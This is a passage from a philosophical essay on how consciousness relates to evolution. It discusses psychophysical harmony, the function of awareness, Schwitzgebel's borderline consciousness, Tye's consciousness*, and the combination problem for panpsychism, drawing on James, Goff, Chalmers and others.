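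People's reports of their experiences also fit those experiences. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make noises. One makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH" and buzzes softly before it prints "LOUD". A single mechanism inside the machine could explain these pairings. The other plays a high note before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A shared mechanism would not be enough to explain these pairings, because the sounds also fit the meanings of the words.

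James's solution was that feelings have effects, but dualists who agree with him still have to explain why pain, rather than pleasure, causes withdrawal. The laws that they think connect feelings to behaviour might have made pleasure cause withdrawal instead. Selection would then have favoured animals that felt pleasure when they were burned, because those animals would have pulled away.

In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch tries to remove this element of luck by arguing that pain makes a subject try to avoid it because it feels bad, and could not have had the opposite effect. She imagines a girl called Maya who has never been able to feel pain. Once cured, Maya steps on a nail and knows immediately, without needing repeated experience, that anyone with this feeling would try to get rid of it. If Mørch is right, selection can explain why injuries hurt, since animals that felt pain when injured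 would do better.

Cutter and Crummett accept that it is hard to imagine pain that nobody tries to escape. But trying also has to move the right muscles, and they see no contradiction in a pain that instead puts out a candle on the other side of the world. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* also defends James's argument but finds Mørch's version unsatisfactory as it stands. Her proposal explains why pain and the wish to escape it go together, but not why that wish makes the body move as it should.

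Identity theorists have a simpler answer. If pain is the state that makes animals avoid damage, it could not have made them seek damage out, and selection favoured pain itself. Cutter and Crummett agree that this would explain the match, but object that nobody could have predicted it. Materialism implies only that pain is some physical state. Before looking at the evidence, they say, we would have no more reason to expect pain to be this state than a state with different effects.

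This objection assumes that pain has no built-in connection with avoidance. Some philosophers think that a sensation is unpleasant only because the person dislikes it. If disliking something partly consists in being disposed to avoid it, many of the alternatives Cutter and Crummett have in mind were never possible. They reply that a mind without a body could have the same experience as someone under torture, and that the experience would be just as bad even though this mind could not avoid anything. But a materialist who thinks pain is a bodily process can deny that such a mind is possible.

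The identity theorist's answer works less well if pain is C-fibre firing regardless of what that firing does. Selection could then have favoured the firing for its effects, but one could still ask why it feels bad. The answer works best if pain is whatever state plays the right part in an animal's behaviour, but Strawson would say this description leaves out the feeling.

Panpsychists who think, like Strawson, that experience does the causing in a brain can explain how it has effects, but they still have to explain why animals have experiences that suit them. The philosopher Adam Pautz, quoted by Cutter and Crummett, asks why matter has exactly the inner qualities needed to produce such experiences. The tiny experiences in the neurons that pull a hand from a fire might have added up to delight, and putting experience into matter from the start doesn't explain why they add up to pain.

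A panpsychist might answer that most experiences in nature belong to things like electrons and don't match any useful behaviour. With so many experiences, a few would match by chance. But the matches recur across many animals and many feelings, which chance would be unlikely to produce.

Cutter and Crummett take harmony as evidence for God, who would have a reason to choose laws that let animals act sensibly on their feelings. To illustrate, they suppose that harmony is 50 times more likely if God exists than if God does not, and that the odds in favour of God's existence start at one to ten. Harmony would then raise those odds to five to one. They allow that a purpose built into nature might explain harmony equally well.

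Pautz has no good answer to the puzzle, but he asks why we shouldn't also infer from the abundance of cheese that there is a God who loves it. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who cares about what is valuable is a less arbitrary hypothesis. But their calculation also assumes that feelings could have been paired with behaviour in many other ways, which an identity theorist can deny.

### What awareness might do for an animal

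There are many proposals about what awareness is for. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein suggest that it commits an animal to one interpretation of what its senses detect. The light that reaches an eye could come from many scenes, and an animal has to settle on one before it can act. Ginsburg and Jablonka connect awareness with unlimited associative learning. Veit (2025) argues in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* that evaluation came first. Suzuki, one of his critics, thinks prediction came first and doubts that awareness is an adaptation.

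The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham argue that awareness is probably an adaptation, even if nobody knows what it does. They reason that several systems have to work together to combine sights, sounds and other sensations into one experience, and that arrangements this complex, like the parts of an eye, rarely arise without selection. Robinson and colleagues reply that an unconscious system might combine the sensations, with awareness as a by-product. Mikhalevich adds that researchers have no independent evidence that awareness is complex or requires many resources. People may assume it is complex because it matters so much to them.

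Mikhalevich also distinguishes between "function" as what a trait does during an animal's life and "function" as the contribution to survival and reproduction that explains why the trait evolved. Awareness could do something now without having evolved to do it.

She applies this to theories, like Veit's, that emphasise valence, the goodness or badness of a mental state. A trout benefits from a state that marks the hook as bad. But if a state can do this without being felt, selection may have favoured valence and produced feeling only as a by-product, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of selection for pumping blood. On these theories, feeling is an adaptation only if it is part of the same trait as valence, and biologists have no agreed way to decide where one trait ends and another begins.

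Godfrey-Smith avoids this problem by denying that experience has a function separate from sensing, evaluating and acting. On his view, there was never a separate trait for selection to keep or discard. Researchers who emphasise learning or evaluation may still be right about which activities mattered, and would be wrong only if they treated feeling as an extra component that makes those activities work.

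### Wilson's case against panpsychism

If awareness evolved because it is useful, one would not expect to find it in things that can't use it. Wilson (2018) uses this reasoning to argue against panpsychism in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*. She proposes that awareness evolved because some activities that help animals are difficult to automate, such as learning a new skill, dealing with other members of the species or reacting to something unexpected. An unconscious device might be able to do them, but she thinks it would need too much energy, and its software and hardware would be too complicated and too likely to fail.

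Part of Wilson's evidence comes from people with blindsight, who can post a letter through a single slot. When they have to choose between a horizontal slot and a vertical one, they don't know what to do. She takes this as a sign that some decisions need awareness, but mentions the objection that the brain damage may have disrupted unconscious processing as well.

Wilson's point about energy has some support. Computers can now follow unfamiliar instructions and plan a series of actions, but the most capable systems use far more power than a brain. Even if these systems feel nothing, the difference in power use doesn't show that feeling makes brains efficient, because brains and computers differ in many other ways.

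Chalmers challenged people to explain why it would be crazy to attribute experience to a thermostat. Wilson answers that a thermostat is "stuck to the wall", with no decisions to make and no use for an experience of its surroundings. She would be astonished to find awareness in one, because nothing would explain its presence.

However, panpsychists can use her own examples to reply. Weight is useful to animals, since it keeps them on the ground. Selection has given mice and elephants weights that suit their ways of life, but it didn't create weight, which every object on Earth has. Fireflies evolved the ability to glow, but stars were shining long before. A panpsychist can likewise say that selection organised experience that already existed.

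Wilson responds that electrons have no sense organs and don't move purposefully, so there is no reason to think they feel anything. She adds that panpsychists have not explained what they mean by "very simple" experience. This is a fair complaint about evidence, and she is right that people can doubt panpsychism without solving the hard problem. But Strawson's argument doesn't rely on signs of feeling in electrons, and the usefulness of awareness has no bearing on it.

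### Why awareness lasted and how it was possible

Wilson thinks it is a mistake to ask what an unconscious duplicate of a person would gain from awareness. That is like asking what a pigeon would gain from wings if it could already do everything that winged pigeons do. She says the real question is how winged pigeons and aware animals came to exist.

Natural selection explains why wings lasted, since pigeons with better wings left more descendants. But explaining how flight is possible at all requires physics. A wing of the right shape pushes air downwards, which lifts the bird.

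If experiments showed that animals learn to avoid injuries much faster when the injuries hurt, biologists would know why selection kept pain, but not why any activity in a nervous system hurts. Selection can only preserve or remove what already exists, so some animal had to feel something before feeling could help it. An explanation of how neurons can feel would also not show whether feeling has a function, because feeling might still be a by-product.

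Kastrup and Coyne both moved too quickly between the questions of whether natural selection can explain awareness and whether awareness had a beginning. Kastrup concluded that awareness had no beginning because it has no function, but the eye's blind spot has no function either, and it had a beginning. Coyne argued that awareness must have evolved because it depends on the brain and brains evolved. If so, awareness had a beginning, but that doesn't explain how a brain can feel.

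William James noticed that harmful things tend to hurt. Natural selection can explain why burns came to hurt in animals that could already feel pain. But why pain drove those animals away from fire, rather than towards it, depends on what pain is.

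## Whether awareness can be partly present

Evolution mostly works through small changes, and every animal closely resembles its parents. On the materialist account, a trout's ancestors include animals that felt something and, further back, organisms that felt nothing. If every creature in that line was either aware or not, then at some point a creature that could feel had a parent that never felt anything, although the two were nearly identical. James accused evolutionists of ignoring this kind of break. There need not have been such a break if, for some creatures in the line, it was neither definitely true nor definitely false that they felt anything.

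The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that anyone with an ordinary materialist view should believe in borderline cases, where there is no settled answer to whether a creature has any experience at all. A faint or blurred experience is not a borderline case in this sense. Someone can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles, yet imagining it definitely feels like something.

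### Degrees and borderline cases

In 2016, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen challenged the common practice of describing a patient as half conscious, or a dog as less conscious than a human. They compared awareness with membership of the United Nations. India and Iceland differ in many ways, but neither is more of a member than the other. Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) quotes Hohwy as saying that "you're always either conscious or not conscious", and that what varies is how much you are conscious of and what you do with it. Doctors might ask whether someone with a severe brain injury is aware of relatives' voices at the bedside or only of unintelligible noise, instead of asking how conscious the person is.

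*4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on a philosophy blog, similarly points out that a patient may be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect. But there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake.

The comparison with the United Nations supports the claim that all aware creatures are equally aware, but it gives weaker support to the claim that there are no borderline cases. UN membership has a sharp boundary because the General Assembly votes on each new member, and nothing in biology corresponds to that vote. A property can also have borderline cases even if all the clear cases have it equally. In Schwitzgebel's example, buses and bicycles are equally vehicles, but a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline case.

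A property can also come in degrees without having borderline cases. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares awareness with a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. He accepts that some experiences are more intense than others, but does not think that having only a weak experience makes it any less true that a creature is aware. Spencer's "nascent" consciousness would have to be a state in which there is no definite answer to whether the light is on.

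### The four options

Schwitzgebel sets out four possible views:

1. Nothing is aware.
2. Everything is aware.
3. Some things are aware and others are not, with a sharp line between them. One species of toad might be barely aware, for example, while an almost identical species is not.
4. Some things are aware, some are not, and others are borderline cases.

Awareness is either everywhere, nowhere, or present in some things and absent from others. In that last case, there either are cases in between or there are not, so there are only four options.

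The first option is close to illusionism, but Schwitzgebel thinks illusionists still face the problem. They deny that people have private felt qualities, yet they need a word for whatever is present when someone looks at a tomato and absent when the brain adjusts their balance unnoticed. Some creatures have that property and others don't, so its boundary must be either sharp or blurred. He argues that most panpsychists have to make the same choice, which leaves only the third and fourth options for nearly everyone.

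He models the fourth on baldness. Some people are definitely bald and others definitely aren't, but baldness has what philosophers would call a graded basis, because it depends on how much hair a person has, which comes in degrees. Nobody becomes bald by losing one particular hair. By contrast, a hydrogen atom's electron is either in its lowest energy state or not (setting aside quantum superpositions), and it doesn't pass gradually from one to the other.

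Every major materialist theory seems to base awareness on something that comes in degrees. If an animal is aware because its brain broadcasts information widely, that information can reach more or fewer systems, for a longer or shorter time. If awareness goes with flexible learning, animals can bridge longer or shorter gaps between signal and reward. If it depends on the brain's model of a body in a stable world, as Merker proposes, that model can be more or less stable, and more or less useful for matching what the animal needs with what is available. Even having a brain is a matter of degree, since some animals have only slight concentrations of neurons. On each theory, an animal is aware if it has enough of something, but none of the theories gives a reason for one exact amount.

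Papineau defends a different kind of indeterminacy. He imagines people who have a word for whale oil and start using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. If their earlier usage didn't settle whether the word meant a substance from whales or anything that served the same purpose, there may be no answer to whether it covers the new product. Similarly, he thinks "consciousness" might refer either to a particular kind of brain state or to the role that state plays, with nothing to decide between them.

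This would leave unsettled whether a creature with internal workings very different from ours was conscious, however complex it was. Schwitzgebel doubts that "consciousness" is indeterminate in this way, because he thinks all experiences share one obvious property and the word refers to that. Even if Papineau is right, each of his candidates probably has a graded basis, so Schwitzgebel's argument from gradedness would still apply.

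### A sudden change

A gradual change can have a sudden result. A wooden beam bends a little more with each added kilogram and then snaps. Awareness may likewise have appeared suddenly as brains slowly became more complex.

Brains sometimes change state very quickly. Closer to Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* describes an epilepsy patient who repeatedly lost consciousness when doctors sent a current through an electrode next to the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons deep in the brain. The loss was reversible each time. Tye takes this as a possible sign of an on/off switch. But another patient is conscious without a working claustrum, so Tye compares the claustrum to a car's ignition key, which a thief can bypass by hotwiring the car.

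Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden changes like this may be common. But every transition would have to be perfectly sharp to rule out borderline cases, and even ice takes time to spread through water. If awareness depends on a brain process that takes some milliseconds to start, awareness would have to begin more sharply than the process itself to have no borderline moment.

He then asks what else changes when awareness appears. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so someone can rest a coin on it or cut it into blocks. If gaining awareness is as big a change for an animal as freezing is for water, many of the animal's abilities should change with it.

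There is little evidence that awareness begins at a sharp boundary. A great deal changes when a person wakes up, but people have experiences while dreaming, so awareness doesn't begin with waking. Dreaming isn't confined to one stage of sleep either, since people report dreams from both REM sleep and other stages. Some patients are apparently aware under general anaesthesia, and the brain's networks don't all change at once as the anaesthetic takes effect. Biologists haven't found a sharp division between two groups of animals, or a moment in a fetus's development when everything changes.

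Schwitzgebel considers it unattractive for a materialist to say that awareness appears suddenly while almost nothing else changes. If awareness *is* the sharing of information in a brain, it can't go from absent to fully present while that sharing hardly changes. Awareness that appeared this way would also have very little effect on what animals do. An epiphenomenalist like Huxley could accept that, but then nobody could tell where awareness begins by observing animals.

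### A pennyworth of awareness

Awareness might instead begin sharply but in a tiny amount. Schwitzgebel calls this the "Luminous Penny View", because someone with a single penny has some money but can buy hardly more than someone with none. A sea anemone might have a barely felt impulse to pull away from something harmful, while a stone feels nothing. Similarly, a person's visual field could shrink to a grey dot, which then vanishes. The step from the dot to nothing is sharp, but it would affect the person's behaviour so little that no researcher would expect to see a sharp change in it.

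Schwitzgebel asks which animal could have only a tiny amount of awareness. Lizards see well, so if they have any visual experience, it presumably contains more than a dot. But it would also be odd if they were aware without any visual experience. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, which also have fairly complex senses. The search leads to simpler and simpler things, and Chalmers followed similar reasoning down to the thermostat. Anyone who stops earlier has to believe that some animal takes in a rich variety of information but has only a tiny amount of experience.

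That may not be as strange as Schwitzgebel suggests. People with blindsight seem to use visual information that they don't experience, so an animal might see in detail without feeling any of it, and have only a crude feeling that something is bad. But that one feeling would also depend on some process in the animal's nerves, which would presumably come in degrees. The defender of the penny would still have to say how much of that process was needed for the first feeling.

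### Trying to imagine it

Most philosophers who reject borderline cases of awareness do so because they cannot conceive of them. Any description of what it would be like for a snail to be a borderline case describes an experience, which would make the snail definitely aware. If there is nothing to describe, the snail seems definitely not to be aware.

Schwitzgebel finds this tempting but thinks the question asks for something contradictory. If it is indeterminate whether being the snail feels like anything, it cannot feel any definite way. He compares the demand to refusing to believe that a shade can be only sort of green until someone matches it to a sample that is definitely green. He also mentions a schoolchild who objects to imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3i sheep, where i is the square root of minus one. Mathematicians still use such numbers without contradiction.

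The comparison with imaginary numbers helps Schwitzgebel only to a limited extent. Mathematicians accept these numbers because they have exact rules for calculating with them, whereas he admits he can say little about borderline awareness except that it lies between the clear cases. He could say more with the right theory. If researchers knew that a workspace of size X was definitely enough for awareness and one of size X minus 1,000 definitely wasn't, they could study animals with workspaces of size X minus 360 and gradually get used to the idea of something in between.

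Papineau, in his review of Tye's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the difficulty by distinguishing two ways of imagining an experience. One is to imagine it from the inside, which, as Nagel observed, means putting oneself into a state that resembles it. If the experience is a borderline case, imagining it this way would at best be a borderline case too, so nobody could bring it clearly to mind. Papineau also cites the philosopher Geoffrey Hall's work on how this vagueness could spread from experience to knowledge. If it is unsettled whether a state is felt, it may also be unsettled whether anyone knows what sort of case it is, and then nobody could definitely identify a borderline case.

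The other way is to imagine the experience from the outside. It is easy to picture an animal whose perceptions are only just available to guide its behavior. If awareness consists in this availability, picturing that animal is already imagining a borderline case. Papineau suspects that the animal doesn't seem like a borderline case only because people still think of awareness as non-physical, much as they once thought of life.

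The difficulty of imagining borderline cases of awareness is only weak evidence against them, because they would be just as hard to imagine if they existed. It is not evidence for them either. Materialists have a separate reason to believe in borderline cases, because the physical basis of awareness seems to come in degrees, but someone who rejects materialism may not accept that reason.

### Simon's argument from words

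Simon wanted an argument that rested on more than a failure of imagination. He starts by claiming that every borderline case of a vague word has a description that would show a fully competent speaker why it is borderline. Among ordinary European men, for example, "five feet ten" shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall". "Borderline tall" wouldn't do, because it doesn't show why he is borderline.

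Simon then looks for such a description of borderline awareness. A physical description might involve a signal that reaches almost enough of a creature's brain to count as broadcast. But if zombies are conceivable, a speaker could know all the physical facts and the rules for using the word "conscious" and still be unable to rule out that the creature feels nothing, so the description would not show that the creature is a borderline case.

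Descriptions of how things feel don't show that awareness can be partly present either. People drifting off to sleep or listening to a sound growing fainter may not notice a moment when experience stops, but there might still be one. Simon concludes that the word "conscious", used for felt experience, has no borderline cases.

A materialist can't dismiss Simon's argument by saying that zombies are impossible, since it requires only that they be conceivable, which many materialists accept. But his first step is open to doubt. Suppose researchers discovered that awareness is a certain rhythm in the brain. An animal whose rhythm was slightly irregular might then be a borderline case, although nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of "conscious".

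Simon considers a similar example and answers that the explanation would come from the discovered identity, not from the rules for using the word, so the description would still not be the kind that vagueness requires. That may be a reason not to call the word "vague", but it wouldn't show that there is a definite answer to whether the animal is aware. Simon also leaves open that awareness could be indeterminate in some other way.

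The philosopher Michael Antony made a related argument that people can grasp a vague concept only if they can picture a series of cases running from one side to the other, such as heads with less and less hair. Schwitzgebel replies that people may not fully grasp the concept of consciousness. In 1500, someone might have thought there was a continuous range between lead and gold. Gold is in fact a distinct element, but people could talk about it successfully long before they knew this.

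### Goff's pillar of salt

If awareness has no borderline cases, it has either a sharp boundary or no boundary. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that "no boundary" is the better option for dualists who, like Chalmers, think that experience is a non-physical property of brains and that basic laws connect the two.

Goff first argues that these dualists have to treat awareness as sharp. According to a popular theory of vagueness, the world is precise and only words are vague, because nobody has chosen between their possible exact meanings. "Tall" could mean at least six feet, or at least six feet one. Goff thinks the dualists' arguments rely on the claim that having the concept of experience is enough to know what experience is. If so, the dualists should be able to identify the possible exact meanings of "experience". They can't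 find any, so on this theory the word isn't vague.

He then retells the biblical story of Lot's wife, but with God turning her into a pillar of salt one particle at a time. If Lot's wife is aware and the pillar isn't, and there are no borderline cases, then a slight adjustment to a single particle ended her experience. The law connecting matter with experience would have to be precise enough to distinguish the arrangement of particles just before that adjustment from the one just after.

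To show how unlikely such a law would be, Goff imagines that a blue balloon turns pink whenever it is made of three kinds of elastic in exact proportions and reaches an exact size. Nobody would believe this was a basic law of nature, and a law that distinguished between two almost identical arrangements of billions of particles would be even less believable. Lot's wife was certainly aware, so Goff concludes that these dualists should believe the pillar is aware too, and the same reasoning applies to a table.

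Goff's argument leads to an unusual kind of panpsychism, in which tables and stones have experience but single particles may not. He points out that a law requiring at least four particles for awareness would not seem so arbitrary, because the number is small. Strawson, by contrast, attributes experience to basic matter but not to every stone.

William Robinson's *A Wake Up Call* rejects Goff's conclusion but agrees that he has raised an important challenge for dualists. Simon's *What Is Acquaintance with Consciousness?*, another reply, examines the idea that the general concept of consciousness acquaints people with what consciousness is. Materialists normally deny that the concept does this fully, so Goff's argument doesn't force them to accept aware tables. Anyone who finds an aware pillar of salt harder to believe in than a borderline case of awareness can also treat the argument as a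 reason to give up this kind of dualism or the theory of vagueness that goes with it.

### Tye's consciousness*

Tye used to believe in borderline cases of awareness. In 1996 he gave the example of someone who hears quieter and quieter sounds through headphones until they can't tell whether they heard anything. He now says that a listener who no longer hears a sound hears silence, which is also an experience. Closer to Truth reports that he supports this with experiments in which silences produced the same illusions about duration as sounds do. He thinks that in other apparent borderline cases, too, someone is definitely experiencing something but it is unclear what. For example, a dental patient may not know whether a sensation is pain or pressure, but definitely feels it.

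In *Vagueness and the evolution of consciousness*, Tye (2021) combines this with the argument from graded bases and finds a paradox. Awareness seems to be sharp, but every physical process that might be awareness is vague. Crick and Koch's proposal, for example, concerned oscillations near 40 hertz, a description that fits endlessly many exact frequency ranges. They can't all be awareness, and nothing favours one over the rest. But if awareness is not physical, it must have emerged in evolution through brute laws, as something sharp that arose from vague processes for no reason. Tye finds that as hard to believe as Strawson does.

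His solution is a property he calls consciousness* (the asterisk is part of the name). It is basic and belongs to the smallest constituents of matter. It has no content and no varieties, so he thinks nothing about it could be vague. Quarks have it, but they are not conscious in the ordinary sense, because a conscious state must also represent something. The experience of seeing red, for example, has consciousness* and represents red.

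A state of an animal's brain acquires consciousness* from its particles if it represents something and is "poised", or ready, to guide action and thought. Tye calls this a transfer. In later work he describes the condition as being in a global workspace. Closer to Truth explains the idea with a group of dancers. Each dancer may be graceful, but the group's grace depends on how they are arranged. The particles in a rock have consciousness*, but nothing in the rock represents anything in the right way, so the rock doesn't have it.

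Tye can therefore say that a foundation for awareness always existed, while conscious states appeared gradually as animals evolved. He thinks honeybees are conscious and box jellyfish are not. He thinks his view avoids the combination problem because what seeing red is like comes from what the visual state represents, not from the experiences of particles.

### When the transfer happens

Papineau objected that the conditions for the transfer are vague too, as Tye admits. If an animal somewhere between a jellyfish and a honeybee has perceptions that only slightly influence what it does, there may be no definite answer to whether those perceptions are poised to guide action. If they nevertheless either definitely receive consciousness* or definitely don't, there must be an exact threshold, and Tye has no more reason to put it in one place than another. He had rejected materialism because its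 threshold would be arbitrary in the same way.

Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget make the same objection in their 2023 review, *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. Tye says in the book that a sharp property can play a vague role. They agree, but reply that on his view a brain state has the property only if its parts are arranged in a certain way, and it can be unsettled whether they are. They add that he has not explained how any arrangement of particles with consciousness* would give it to the whole.

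A difficulty remains even if every particle either definitely has consciousness* or definitely lacks it. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), P. D. Magnus imagines that someone spills a box of particles from deep space on him. The particles lack consciousness*, and they replace some of the electrons in his body. One or two replacements would surely not make him unconscious, but what about a thousand, or all of them? Schwitzgebel suggests that Tye might say a single particle with consciousness* is enough, but thinks this answer would seem ad hoc.

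Tye also replied to the post, saying that borderline cases concern only *what* someone is conscious of, and that consciousness* itself is either on or off. His reply clarifies his view but doesn't explain how the transfer could be all or nothing when its conditions are not.

Papineau thinks Tye should simply have said that awareness is poised representation and that it is vague. Mendelovici and Bourget point out that materialists could instead make their theories precise, for instance by identifying awareness with oscillations between exactly 39.12409825 and 40.185282624 hertz. The example shows that materialism doesn't strictly require borderline cases, though it is not a serious proposal.

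Such a materialist would have to explain why oscillations just outside the range are not felt, and accept that a tiny physical difference can separate feeling something from feeling nothing. But the range would no longer seem arbitrary if someone could explain why only oscillations within it are felt. Tye's puzzle is therefore partly an instance of the explanatory gap, and attributing the basic property to particles does not close that gap.

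### Pairs of electrons

Panpsychists don't think awareness ever began, and Schwitzgebel uses electrons to test whether this lets them avoid the dispute. If a single electron is aware, is every pair of electrons also aware, as a pair? If so, is every other collection of particles aware too, however scattered, such as one electron in a trout, one in the Moon and one in a distant star?

Three particles can form seven collections (counting single particles), and each particle belongs to four of them. Every additional particle doubles the number of collections each one belongs to. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles. If every collection were aware, the number of aware things that each particle in a trout belonged to would have something like 10⁷⁹ digits.

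The philosopher Luke Roelofs may be willing to accept that even a random scattering of particles is aware as a whole. Most panpsychists want to say that a trout is and the scattering isn't, so they need a boundary between collections that are aware as wholes and collections that aren't. If scattered particles were brought together one at a time until they formed a trout, either one particle's arrival would suddenly produce a trout's experience, or at some stages it would be unsettled whether the collection had an experience of its own. Materialists face the same choice between a sharp line and borderline cases.

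Panpsychists have one advantage here, because they can say that experience is definitely present in all particles and that only the existence of a larger subject is unsettled. But the origin of awareness in animals is about larger subjects. For some collections of particles, it would still be unsettled whether being that collection felt like anything, and this is what philosophers find so hard to imagine about a snail.

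Simon also allows an exception that may help them. Many panpsychists hold a version of Russellian monism, the view that physicists describe only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that its unknown inner nature accounts for experience. Simon thinks that if people came to understand that inner nature, they might be able to describe borderline cases of awareness after all. But a panpsychist who accepts borderline cases on these grounds can no longer argue that materialism must be false because awareness has no borderline cases.

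### A beginning without a first moment

If Schwitzgebel is right, no animal was the first to feel, though not for Reber's reason. Awareness would have begun the way baldness does, with no exact starting point. James assumed that either nothing new had appeared or something entirely new had, however small. Borderline cases would be a third possibility. They would also fit Godfrey-Smith's expectation that some animals fall between having experience and lacking it.

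Which animals are borderline depends on which theory of awareness is correct. If awareness requires the flexible learning that bees show and sea slugs apparently lack, land snails and slugs might be borderline. If it requires a sophisticated representation of oneself, even some social mammals and birds might be. Schwitzgebel suggests looking for borderline states in humans too, such as in fetuses or during some transitions into and out of sleep. People usually see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds before a mask covers it, but usually miss one shown for only 30. In between, they are often unsure, and he thinks some of these perceptions may be borderline.

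Even if awareness began gradually, its beginning would still need an explanation. Gradual balding isn't puzzling, because being bald just is having little hair. Schwitzgebel assumes that awareness depends on some property of brains in a similarly ordinary way, and argues from this that awareness must have borderline cases. He therefore can't use those cases as evidence for the assumption.

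## What panpsychism must explain about animal minds

Panpsychists deny that experience ever began, so they don't have to explain how it first appeared. But there was a time before any animal felt anything, and they still have to explain how animals came to feel. The particles in a trout are far older than the trout, and even if each of them has a little experience, it doesn't follow that the fish feels the hook. William James gave the classic statement of this difficulty in 1890, and William Seager named it the combination problem in 1995.

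### James's hundred feelings

James asked his readers to imagine packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would remain "shut in its own skin, windowless", knowing nothing of the others. If the group as a whole also had a feeling, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and "a totally new fact". Some "curious physical law" might create it whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from the original hundred. Similarly, if twelve men each think of one word from a twelve-word sentence, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however close together they stand.

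James was arguing partly against Spencer, who thought that ordinary feelings were compounds of tiny ones. People hear taps as separate noises up to about sixteen a second, but faster taps sound like a continuous tone. Spencer concluded that the tone was many little feelings fused together. James answered that the fusing could happen in the nerves, before there is any feeling. A frog's muscle twitches once for each electric shock if the shocks come slowly, but rapid shocks produce a single steady contraction. Rapid taps might likewise cause one slow process in the brain, which might come with one feeling that has no smaller feelings in it.

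James also pointed out that brain damage can divide a mind. When damage cuts off the part of the brain that handles heard words, those words lose all connection with the person's other ideas. If specks of experience fused by themselves, cutting the nerve fibres between two parts of a brain shouldn't matter, because the specks on either side could still combine. Panpsychists can accept such divisions only if they say that physical connections determine which specks combine.

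James himself had a broader reason for rejecting combination, because he thought that nothing ever really combines. In his view, water is only "the old atoms in the new position", and its supposedly new properties are effects on other things, such as our senses. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, finds this view easy to reject, since most philosophers think molecules exist whether or not anyone perceives them. But James's example of the hundred feelings is still a problem for people who believe that atoms make up water.

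In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff tries to explain why. He had once argued that seven stacked Lego bricks must make a tower, whereas seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum need not make an eighth who sees white. He came to think this argument was too hasty, because someone can deny without contradiction that the bricks make up any further object.

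He thinks the real difference is that we can't tell what plastic is just by thinking about it, so there may be a hidden reason why the bricks must make a tower. But someone who attends to a pain knows what it is to feel that way, and nothing relevant is hidden. If we can imagine the seven subjects without an eighth, and fully understand what we are imagining, then they could exist without one. Many materialists deny that attending to a pain reveals its nature. A panpsychist could deny it too, but would then lose one of the main arguments against materialism.

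### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers divides the combination problem into problems about subjects, qualities and structure. James's objection concerns subjects, the beings that have experiences. Chalmers sharpens it with a panpsychist version of the zombie. A trout zombie of this kind would be an exact copy of a trout in which every particle has the same experience as in the real trout, yet there would be nothing it is like to be the fish. If such a copy is possible, the particles' experiences do not fully explain the trout's. Many panpsychists reject materialism because they can imagine ordinary zombies, so they cannot easily dismiss this one.

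The problem of qualities is to explain how a few simple feelings could produce so many different ones. Physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge. If the inner nature of each is a single felt quality, there are equally few basic qualities, yet people experience scarlet, cinnamon, itches and the sound of a clarinet. Red and white in the same place make pink, but it is hard to see how red in one particle and white in another could make anyone experience pink. A panpsychist could instead suppose that there are as many basic qualities as colours, smells and sounds. Most of these qualities would then match no physical property, and it would be unclear how they could affect anything.

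Experience also has a structure that doesn't match the brain's. Someone looking at a plain red wall has a smooth, continuous experience, but their brain consists of billions of separate cells. If experience is the inner nature of the brain, we might expect the two to have the same structure. Chalmers considers this one of the more powerful objections. He thinks panpsychists should reply that experience follows the information in the brain, not its physical layout, much as a stored photograph has a structure that isn't visible in the chips that hold it. But they would still have to explain why small experiences combine according to information.

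Solving one of these problems may not help with the others, and may even make them harder to solve. Chalmers compares the panpsychist's task to juggling seven balls with both hands tied behind one's back.

### Goff's charge against Strawson

In *Experiences Don't Sum*, Goff (2006) used the combination problem against Strawson, who had argued that experience could not emerge from matter that lacked it. Suppose a brain consists of a billion particles, each in slight pain. Nothing about their arrangement explains why there should be another subject in addition to the billion. Goff called the appearance of that subject "as brute and miraculous" as the emergence of experience from matter that has none.

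Strawson had anticipated the worry, writing that the experience of a human or a sea snail need not resemble that of a particle, any more than a molecule resembles an electron. He saw no radical jump between them, since all of it is experience, but he admitted that this did not explain the details. Goff replied that even when two things are of the same general kind, it may be unclear how one could make up the other. He thought Strawson simply had faith that combination must happen somehow, and asked how this differed from the materialist's faith that experience must somehow emerge.

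This is a strong reply to Strawson, because it holds him to his own standard. Goff also made the bolder claim that combination is contradictory. He imagined ten particles in slight pain that together make up a whole in severe pain. If their experiences are parts of the whole's experience, he argued, the whole must also feel slight pain, but it feels only severe pain.

That argument is less convincing, because a tall tower can consist of short bricks. Goff would answer that experience is different, because he agrees with James that a feeling is exactly what it feels like. But as Chalmers suggests, introspection might reveal what severe pain is without revealing what makes it up on a particular occasion.

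Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, find two competing interpretations of the combination problem in the literature, one that combination is unexplained and the other that it is impossible. If it is only unexplained, panpsychists are in much the same position as materialists, but if it is impossible, panpsychists who rely on it are wrong.

Goff has since tried several answers himself. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), he still argued that panpsychism could not explain the kind of consciousness people already have reason to believe in. He later proposed a special relation that binds small subjects together. Kastrup's *On changes of mind* (2020) reports that Goff started from a conscious universe in his 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, but had returned to conscious particles by *Galileo's Error*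 in 2019. In 2024, Goff defended a new version of the conscious universe.

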